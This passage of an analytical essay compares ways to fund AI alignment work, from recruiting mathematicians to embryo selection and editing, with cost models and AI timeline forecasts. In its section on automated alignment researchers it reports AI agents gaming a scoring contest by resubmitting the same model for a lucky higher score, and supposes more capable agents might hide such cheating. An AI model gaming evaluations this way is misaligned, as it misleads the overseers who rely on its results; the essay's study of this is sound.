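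This assumes that people become better judges of their own ideas as they become more intelligent. Linus Pauling was one of the best chemists of his century and was still wrong about vitamin C. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they mean people much more intelligent than Pauling, but nobody has observed such people.

They think enhancement deserves much more money than it gets. Their plan depends on a halt to frontier AI development, but they want AI companies shut down whether or not anyone pursues enhancement, so people who dislike the biology can support the halt and debate enhancement later.

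*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal to biotechnology researchers and funders, adds that smarter people could help even if they never solved alignment. They might design better treaties, or speed up medicine and science so much that there would be less reason to hurry towards superhuman AI. That last hope seems optimistic, since companies would still want the profits.

### Choosing among embryos

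Parents can already buy one of the methods, embryo selection. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos. A company reads each embryo's DNA and calculates a polygenic score, a prediction made by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. The parents then use the scores to choose which embryo to implant.

According to *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction*, the American company Genomic Prediction offered a test that flagged embryos with a predicted IQ below 75 but would not identify those with high predicted IQs, though its co-founder Stephen Hsu expected the public to demand that too. Nucleus Genomics now sells intelligence predictions along with screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*.

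Compared with implanting an embryo at random, the expected gain in IQ is

gain = i × 15 × √R² × √½

where i is how far the best of the embryos typically lies above their average (1.54 standard deviations for ten embryos), 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and R² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains. The last term is there because siblings have only half the genetic variance of the whole population. With ten embryos and a score that explains 10% of the variance, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × 0.316 × 0.707, or about 5 points.

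This assumes that the score works as well between siblings as between strangers, and many scores don't. If educated parents tend to have a certain variant and also send their children to better schools, the variant will seem to raise IQ even if it does nothing. Siblings share a home, so such a variant doesn't help in choosing between them. In *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction*, the effects of scores on IQ and school achievement were on average 60% smaller within families. A loss of that size would cut the 5 points to 2. According to *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a 2024 review, the problem mostly affects cognitive and behavioural traits, so a company's success in predicting disease is little evidence that its IQ scores work.

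The effect of a newer commercial score shrinks much less within families. Its developers tested it on 4,642 pairs of British siblings and found a 12% drop. They built the score without data on years of schooling, which other scores rely on. Siblings who differed by one standard deviation on the score differed on average by 0.355 standard deviations on a short reasoning test. The developers adjust this to 0.456 to account for the test's unreliability. Because they sell the score, they have not published their full method, so outsiders can't reproduce the score.

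The table compares this result with other estimates. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a geneticist's sceptical essay, gives a figure for published scores and a ceiling for any score of this kind. *Embryo selection* estimates what a perfect score using common genetic variants could do. *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) in effect assumed a score that captured half of all the variance in IQ.

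| Estimate | Variance explained | Gain from ten embryos (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores, from the sceptical essay | 4.9% | 3.6 |
| Worked example above | 10% | 5.2 |
| Newer commercial score, unadjusted | 13% | 5.8 |
| Ceiling in the sceptical essay | 14% | 6.1 |
| Newer commercial score, adjusted | 21% | 7.4 |
| Perfect score using common variants | 33% | 9 |
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% | 11.5 |

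The adjusted commercial score exceeds the sceptic's ceiling, probably because that ceiling also came from short, unreliable tests. A fair estimate for late 2026 is therefore 4 to 7 points, about half of what Shulman and Bostrom calculated. For comparison, one person's score typically changes by 8 points between two tests a month apart, according to the sceptical essay. Even Shulman and Bostrom expected the effects of selection over 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic.

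Nucleus advertises a larger number, a projected difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the gain over a random choice is half as large, or about 7 points. Komando (2026) reports in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* that doctors and geneticists have urged caution about the claim.

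Ten healthy embryos is also optimistic for one couple. With five, the worked example gives 3.9 points instead of 5.2, and with twenty it gives only 6.3. Some implanted embryos never lead to a birth, so parents may end up with their second or third choice.

### What a few points do to the tail

A small rise in average IQ produces a proportionally larger rise in the number of very high scorers. About 0.135% of people score above 145. If everyone's IQ rose by 5 points, 0.38% would, nearly three times as many. A 15-point rise would take the share to 2.3%, about 17 times the current share.

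But only children born from selected embryos benefit. Suppose that 100,000 babies a year, roughly the number born through IVF in the United States, came from embryos selected for a 5-point IQ gain. The number who would score above 145 would rise from 135 to about 380. Roughly 4,900 of the 3.6 million babies born in the country each year would score that high without selection, so selection would raise the national total by about 5%.

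Embryo selection also would not produce the people Yudkowsky and Soares want. The highest scorer among those 100,000 babies would probably be about 4.7 standard deviations above average. If IQ follows a bell curve worldwide, about 10,000 people alive today are at least that far above average. Embryo selection would slowly increase the number of very capable people, but it would not make anyone more capable than the most capable people now.

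### Selecting again and again

Iterated embryo selection could in theory go much further. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. According to *iterated embryo selection*, an Effective Altruism Forum topic page, this could raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations in a fraction of the time it takes one person to mature. MIRI's *New Paper* traces the idea to the institute's 2009 work. Shulman and Bostrom later estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten would add at most 65 points. At the worked example's 5 points a round, five rounds would add about 25.

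The main thing missing is a way to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Katsuhiko Hayashi made mouse eggs this way in 2016, and they produced healthy pups that had pups of their own. According to Conception's *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026), the company has since turned human blood cells into stem cells and grown them into miniature ovaries containing early eggs. These eggs have begun the cell division that halves the number of chromosomes, but they are not yet mature enough to be fertilised.

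Sperm are at a similar stage. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania transplanted human stem cells into mice, where some began the cell division that leads to sperm, according to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*. None finished maturing, as Infobae's *Espermatozoides cultivados en laboratorio* (2026) also reports. Another group made human eggs from skin cells without using stem cells. It used the technique that cloned Dolly the sheep, according to Vazquez's *Creados óvulos humanos fecundables a partir de células de la piel* (2026). Sperm could fertilise these eggs, but the work is preliminary.

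The first use of such eggs would probably be a single round of selection among more embryos. In the worked example, selecting from a hundred embryos would give 8.4 points, and selecting from a thousand would give about 11.

### Editing embryos

Selection can only use variants that the parents already carry, while editing could add others. In June 2026 a Columbia University team made precise changes to single-cell human embryos with base editing, which alters a DNA letter without cutting both strands. This avoids the chromosome damage that older CRISPR methods cause (Moran, *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome*). Some scientists fear the result could "open the floodgates" (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). Engineered embryos have long alarmed bioethicists (Irish Times, 2026, *Recent advances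 in human embryo gene editing raise more questions*).

These experiments concern disease genes, where one correction may be enough. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that even for such edits, the start-up Origin Genomics was still testing its technique in cells in September. Intelligence, by contrast, depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. If each edit added 0.2 IQ points, a 15-point gain would take 75 edits. If each edit had a 1% chance of causing a harmful mistake, the chance of at least one would be 53%.

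Scientists also don't know which variants to edit. A polygenic score can work well using a variant that lies near the one with the real effect, because the two are usually inherited together. But editing that nearby variant would achieve nothing. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Jonathan Anomaly of the embryo-screening company Herasight says that editing many sites at once "may be quite a few years away".

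### Changing adult brains

Yudkowsky and Soares's appeal also links to a 2023 analysis by Denecke and Korpan, who argue that adults might be able to become much more intelligent by editing their own brain cells. Funders should find this method the most attractive, because it would not require a long wait and the volunteers could be people who already work on alignment.

It is also the least developed. In 2025 doctors treated a baby with a dangerous genetic disorder using custom-made base editors, but these had to fix only one gene, in the liver. A brain has tens of billions of neurons, and an editor would have to reach a large share of them and make many changes in each. Many of the relevant variants may also act while the brain is developing, in which case changing them at 30 would have little effect. Nobody has shown that such editing makes any adult more intelligent.

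Brain implants already let some paralysed people type or move a cursor. These implants restore a lost ability, and no implant is known to make a healthy person better at solving problems.

### Beyond the measured range

Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the polygenic score itself by about 1.1 standard deviations (1.54 × 0.707). After three rounds, children from an average family would have scores more than three standard deviations above the mean, where geneticists have almost no data.

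Predictions from polygenic scores hold up well within the range researchers have studied. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* found a linear relationship between scores and ability, and people three standard deviations higher on the score were one to two standard deviations higher in cognitive and educational outcomes. Animal breeders have also pushed traits such as milk yield far beyond their original range. But breeders can see how each generation turns out before breeding the next. Iterated embryo selection skips that check, so a harmful combination of variants might go unnoticed until the children were born or even grown up.

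*Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* gives two more reasons for doubt. A score calculated from today's adults may work less well for children who grow up in a different environment, and selecting for one trait can change others. For example, variants associated with more schooling may also raise the risk of bipolar disorder. The newer commercial score's developers found mostly good associations, including fewer symptoms of attention disorders and psychosis, but only in people within the normal range.

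A higher IQ also doesn't guarantee greater research ability. Suppose IQ correlates at 0.31 with the logarithm of research output, the same as the correlation between ability tests and job performance in recent estimates, and that this logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. A 5-point gain would then raise typical output by about 11%, and a 15-point gain by 36%. Yudkowsky and Soares care most about whether researchers notice when they are fooling themselves. No polygenic score predicts that trait, and nobody can measure it well enough to build such a score.

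### Twenty years, then a choice of career

An embryo chosen in early 2027 would be born by the end of that year, turn 22 in 2049 and probably finish a doctorate in the mid-2050s. A prodigy might contribute a few years sooner.

The more powerful methods would take longer. The forum's page on *iterated embryo selection* cites a median forecast of 2033 for the first birth from eggs or sperm made from stem cells. If scientists then needed five years for five rounds of selection, the babies would be born around 2039 and turn 22 around 2061. Cautious scientists would also want to watch the first few children grow up before creating many more.

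The children would then choose their own careers. Many of the gifted Americans who scored in the top 0.01% as children went into law, medicine or business, and there is no reason to expect enhanced people to differ. About 800 million people aged 20 to 64 live in rich countries, and roughly 1.1 million of them should have an IQ above 145. Even if all 600 or so technical AI safety researchers were among them, they would make up only one in 1,800 of that group. At that rate, the 250 additional high scorers that embryo selection would produce each year would supply one more safety researcher every seven years.

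The share could rise a great deal if alignment became a famous problem, but a funder of the creation strategy would still have to recruit the people it had helped create. AI companies would also compete for them, and some of these people would do capabilities research. A halt would remove capabilities research as an option, which is another reason Yudkowsky and Soares's plan makes little sense without one.

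A funder could instead support families who already care about AI safety, or arrange for the children to meet alignment researchers. Americans who become inventors tend to invent the same kinds of things as the adults they grew up around, so early contact might lead some of the children into alignment research. It could also put a heavy burden on a child whose parents chose them to save the world.

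### Safety, consent and fairness

Porneso (2026) reports in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional organisations have called the sale of these predictions premature and reckless, and that scientists are divided. Selection itself adds little physical risk for couples already having IVF, since they might have implanted any of the embryos anyway. Editing is more dangerous, because a mistake could affect the child's whole body and pass to later generations.

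An embryo can't consent to being selected or edited. Supporters reply that no child consents to their genes. In defense of selection, they can add that a different choice would have produced a different child, so the child who was born has not lost anything. This second argument doesn't work for editing, which changes an embryo that could have grown up without the edits. An adult volunteer can consent, although it would be hard to explain the risks of something nobody has tried.

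Other critics worry about what happens when many parents take part. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) objects that screening companies pressure parents to make their children compete from the first moments of life. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) points out that some families are already buying a possible advantage that others can't. Governments could pay for the tests, as some do for IVF, but the tests still wouldn't work equally well for everyone. The newer commercial score kept only about 66% of its strength among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans, compared with its strength among Americans of European ancestry.

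Public opposition may be weaker than it was. Older surveys found that between 13% and 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compared this with attitudes to IVF, which became much more popular after the first IVF baby was born in 1978. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of people in a newer study were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. This doesn't show that people would select embryos for exceptionally high intelligence, though.

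A group of unusually intelligent people might also seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares think a well-designed institution could prevent this if the people were already visibly altruistic and became more intelligent only slowly. Critics find it inconsistent to distrust AI because nobody understands how it works, yet trust enhanced brains that nobody understands either. The usual reply is that modestly enhanced people would keep their human motives, while an AI can produce kind words without caring about anyone. This reply is reasonable for a gain of 5 or 10 IQ points, but such a gain would not take researchers beyond Einstein, and past experience of human nature becomes a less reliable guide as the enhancement gets larger.

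## Comparing the two strategies by the time available

A mathematician who takes up alignment now could be doing useful work by the end of 2028, while a child conceived now could not do any until the 2050s. Human researchers will have to make most of their contribution to alignment before AI overtakes people at research, so which strategy achieves more depends on when that happens.

### A simple model

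A rough way to compare the strategies is to calculate

contribution = people approached × share who join × output × years left

where output is what each person does in a year, as a multiple of what a typical alignment researcher does, and years left is the time between the end of their training and the arrival of AI that does research better than people. The result is in researcher-years of typical work. Suppose a funder has $100 million to bring people into the field, and other employers pay their salaries afterwards. Every number in this table is an assumption.

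| Group | People approached | Share who join | Output | Years before useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eminent recruits | 200 | 10% | 5 | 2 |
| Overlooked adults | 333 | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| Children from embryo selection | 10,000 | 1% | 0.11 | 28 |
| Strongly enhanced children | 1,000 | 5% | 10 | 35 |

Each eminent recruit receives a single payment of $5 million, Colbourn's figure for one year. An output of five allows for the large differences between physicists' careers and for what recruits lose by changing field. The overlooked adults are trained researchers who lack a visa or the money to move. Moving each one and funding a trial fellowship costs $300,000.

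Embryo selection costs $10,000 per child. Its output figure is only 0.11 because most of these parents would have had a child anyway, and a gain of 5 IQ points raises that child's output by about 11%. The last row is for repeated selection, which costs $100,000 per child and assumes that births start in about 2039 and careers begin at 22.

| Group | AI in 3 years | AI in 15 years | AI in 40 years |
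|---|---|---|---|
| Eminent recruits | 100 | 1,300 | 2,500 |
| Overlooked adults | 170 | 2,200 | 6,300 |
| Children from embryo selection | 0 | 0 | 130 |
| Strongly enhanced children | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |

In the last column, eminent recruits retire after 25 useful years, while the younger overlooked adults work for 38.

The overlooked adults lead in every column, but with 3 or 15 years left their lead over eminent recruits is fragile. It disappears if each eminent recruit does the work of more than eight typical researchers or costs less than $3 million. With three years left, it also disappears if eminent recruits learn the field in one year instead of two. With 15 years left, whether eminent recruits stay in the field matters more. If they return to their old subject after five useful years, their total falls from 1,300 to 500.

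A funder's assumptions about the enhanced children's ability or choice of career don't affect the first two columns, because none of the children will have finished school by then. In the 40-year column, their total depends heavily on when the first of them are born. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (TsviBT, 2025) describes the powerful methods as "plausibly feasible in the next two decades". If the first births came in 2045 instead of 2039, the oldest children would turn 22 in 2067, and the total would fall from 2,500 to zero.

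TsviBT thinks the bottleneck is getting an engineered cell into the right epigenomic state (the chemical marks that control which genes are active) to become a healthy baby. Money might speed that up, but it can't shorten childhood. The assumption of tenfold output is also generous. Shulman and Bostrom expected five rounds of selection to add at most 65 IQ points. If every 5 points raise output by 11%, even that gain would multiply output by about four.

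### How soon forecasters expect it

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, thinks AI will probably overtake human researchers in much less than three years. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. This means AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

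Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and its guess that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration. This surprised them. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had barely changed their forecast dates in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and even Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman researcher soonest, gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

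The dates could easily move again. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the estimate covers only one company. The AI Futures Project has also overestimated the pace of progress before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. But the group's revisions during 2026 have all moved the dates earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, Kokotajlo's date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

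If the November forecast is right, none of the four groups in the model contributes anything, because nobody who starts learning the field now will finish in time. Only people who already know machine learning could help. According to a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic is moving a significant number of its capabilities researchers to alignment and safety. These researchers can start almost immediately, and their employer doesn't have to outbid anyone for them.

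### Six weeks and several decades

Companies can also put off the date. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). At the end of November he announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

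Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have paused anyway. Even if the delay is real, research continues during it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

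Amodei also wants a law that would ban using each much more capable model for capabilities research during its first 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects this to delay AI that can do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. Five months would give the 600 or so people in technical AI safety another 250 researcher-years, which is more than the $100 million fund would buy from any group if AI arrives in three years.

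A six-week delay would make no difference to enhanced children. Covering 28 years would take about 240 such delays in a row, even if each held AI back by the full six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible and an international agreement to slow down for many years, but that slowdown could still end before a child born in 2027 left school.

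Suppose governments stopped AI development for half a century. In the model, strongly enhanced children would overtake the overlooked adults if AI arrived after about 2074, because the adults would have retired by then while the children would still be working. But a funder who expected a long halt could invest the money. At 3% a year above inflation, $100 million would grow to about $280 million by 2061, when the first enhanced children would start work. That would pay for about 470 overlooked adults, who would soon do nearly as much each year as 50 enhanced researchers, each with ten times the typical output. Even a long halt therefore gives the creation strategy a clear advantage only if enhanced people can do something that a larger group of ordinary researchers cannot.

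### AI agents as alignment researchers

AI may also do much of the alignment research itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of AI agents ten problems that researchers can already measure, such as deception, flattery and being tricked by users into breaking rules. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, and shared the results.

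On each safety test, a method's score was

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

so raising a model from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores across several tests. If a method did nothing on one test, its overall score was therefore zero, however well it did on the others. A method also failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

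For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three, no human idea improved safety without damaging the model's other abilities. Agents that started with a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

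The contest favoured the agents because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The researchers also may not have been the best in the field. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. But the agents' methods also worked on larger models and on tests the agents had never seen, so they had not merely learned to pass particular tests. In a separate trial, an agent spent 60 hours improving an early version of a model more capable than itself, which then scored 65% on an alignment audit. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

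The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150. At $4 an hour, the $100 million fund would buy 25 million hours, or 12,500 working years, before paying for experiments. With three years left, the agents would contribute more than the overlooked adults if an hour of an agent's work were worth 1.4% of an hour of a typical researcher's.

It could be worth less than that on problems where nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which people can check by experiment, from conceptual research, which they can check only by thinking. He expects AI to take over the empirical research more easily and then help people find better ways to check the conceptual research. That plan seems reasonable, but people's current judgments are unreliable, since safety researchers barely agreed with one another when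 they judged research proposals in *TASTE*.

Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 2.4% of the methods, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. The agents made little effort to hide it, but a more capable agent optimizing for a high score might try harder. Somebody also has to notice a new kind of failure and devise a test for it before agents can work on it. People who are good at catching cheating, or at noticing new failures and devising tests for them, will become more valuable as the agents improve.

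### Which mathematical skills stay scarce

Colbourn wanted to hire people like Terence Tao because they could solve problems that nobody else could. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open mathematics problems it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the model fully solved 63% of the 372, and that at least three of the results are of the kind that wins Fields Medals. They estimate the cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost no more than successful ones, all 4,000 attempts together cost less than one of Colbourn's fellows would for a year, excluding the cost of building the model. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026).

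Only 21% of OpenAI's results came from searching for a single counterexample. Roman Sauer, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found that the model had used a favourite trick of his, from two papers on geometry, to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative". Tsimerman looked well suited to a change of field because he, too, had carried a tool from one area of mathematics to another.

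The ability to solve a precisely stated problem is now a poor reason to pay someone $5 million. Prizes and Olympiad scores largely measure that ability, so they have become worse guides to whom an alignment funder should hire.

People who formulate research problems may be harder for AI to replace than people who solve them. OpenAI could give its model 4,000 problems because mathematicians had spent generations formulating them. Alignment has no such list, and Aaronson never found a mathematical definition of an AI that loves humanity. A recruit who turned a vague worry about AI into 20 precise questions could have an AI model attempt them all for perhaps $20,000. In the comparison model, that recruit's output might be far above five, while a brilliant problem solver's could be close to one.

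Software can check a proof, but people still have to judge whether the proof's assumptions fit a real AI system. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects mathematicians who understand the new ideas to find many uses for them, unless people are happy to leave the understanding to AI as well. People may have little choice but to do so. The agents in Chen's study didn't benefit from human direction, so we can't safely assume that choosing good questions will still be a human skill in 15 years.

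### Could enhanced people do what others can't?

The model adds up researcher-years, which is valid only if ten ordinary researchers can replace one who is ten times as productive. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that assumption. If alignment requires people more capable than Einstein, the recruits and overlooked adults together contribute nothing, and one enhanced person might contribute more than all of them.

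Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. He argues that if people can work out how to build a safe superintelligence, they can also build a safe AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, which is easier, and then use its help. Enhanced people matter most if no amount of work at that level would be enough, but he worries that the world would have to hold AI back for too long while waiting for them.

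Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that only enhanced people can solve alignment, a 5% chance of a halt that lasts long enough, and a 50% chance that the biology works. If these are independent, enhancement has a 1 in 200 chance of making the difference. With human survival at stake, that is worth some money. But raising the chance of a halt from 5% to 10% would double that chance, as would making the biology certain to work. A halt would also help everyone else working on alignment. Someone who believes Yudkowsky and Soares should therefore probably fund the campaign for a halt before the biology.

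*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* expresses the hope that smarter people would speed up science and so make superhuman AI less urgent. That hope has also weakened, because AI is already speeding up mathematics, several decades before any enhanced child could.

### What recruits could leave behind

Recruits could also make later researchers, enhanced or not, more productive by writing textbooks, designing tests and training students. Suppose each eminent recruit takes on one new student a year once they know the field, and each student needs four years of training. If AI arrives in 15 years, the students will add 45 researcher-years per recruit. That brings the total for 20 recruits to 2,200 researcher-years, the same as for the overlooked adults if those adults train nobody. If AI arrives in three years, no student will finish training in time.

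This is a good reason to prefer recruits who want to teach, as Russell did. It is less clear that enhanced researchers would want the work they inherited. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that today's researchers are like alchemists, enhanced researchers may have to discard most of that work, although a record of which ideas failed would still save them time.

### Training existing researchers for longer

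A funder could also try to make current researchers better. Most people spend three or four years on a first degree and perhaps another two on a master's, while the Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months. Nobody seems to have tried training alignment researchers intensively for several years before concluding that the field needs different people.

If AI arrives in T years and the training takes L years of full-time study, it pays off only if it multiplies a researcher's output by more than

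T / (T − L)

If AI arrives in three years, two years of full-time training would have to triple a researcher's output to make up for the lost research time. The required increase falls to 15% if AI arrives in 15 years, and to 5% if it arrives in 40. Part-time training would take less time away from research. If it made 600 researchers 10% more productive, the field would gain the equivalent of 60 researchers without recruiting anyone.

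It is hard to know what to teach in a field with few settled methods. Researchers could predict the results of experiments before running them, then have their predictions scored. Chen and colleagues propose training AI to do this, so that agents don't waste long experiments on bad ideas. People could practise on the same experiments, and a funder would learn within months whether their judgement was improving. That would be a cheap way to test whether good research judgement can be learned or is a rare gift.

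### Paying for both

The two strategies compete for money but hardly for people, since most biologists trying to make human eggs from stem cells would not otherwise be doing alignment research. TsviBT thinks strong enhancement would take much less than a Manhattan Project, so a modest grant for a neglected step might matter. But parents and fertility companies have their own reasons to pay for much of this research.

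Uncertainty about when AI will arrive doesn't by itself justify an even split. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 60% chance that AI arrives in three years, a 30% chance that it takes 15 and a 10% chance that it takes 40. The expected contributions are about 1,400 researcher-years from overlooked adults, 700 from eminent recruits, 250 from strongly enhanced children and 13 from embryo selection. Spending on both strategies makes more sense if good recruits run out, or if the funder thinks there is some chance that only enhanced people can solve the problem.

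Recruitment is also more urgent than enhancement. If AI arrives in three years, someone who needs two years of training and is hired a year from now would finish just as it arrives, and the whole investment would be wasted. Delaying funding for the biology by three years would lengthen the wait for enhanced researchers from 35 years to 38. A funder could therefore hire people now and put off most spending on enhancement until a long halt in AI development looked likely.
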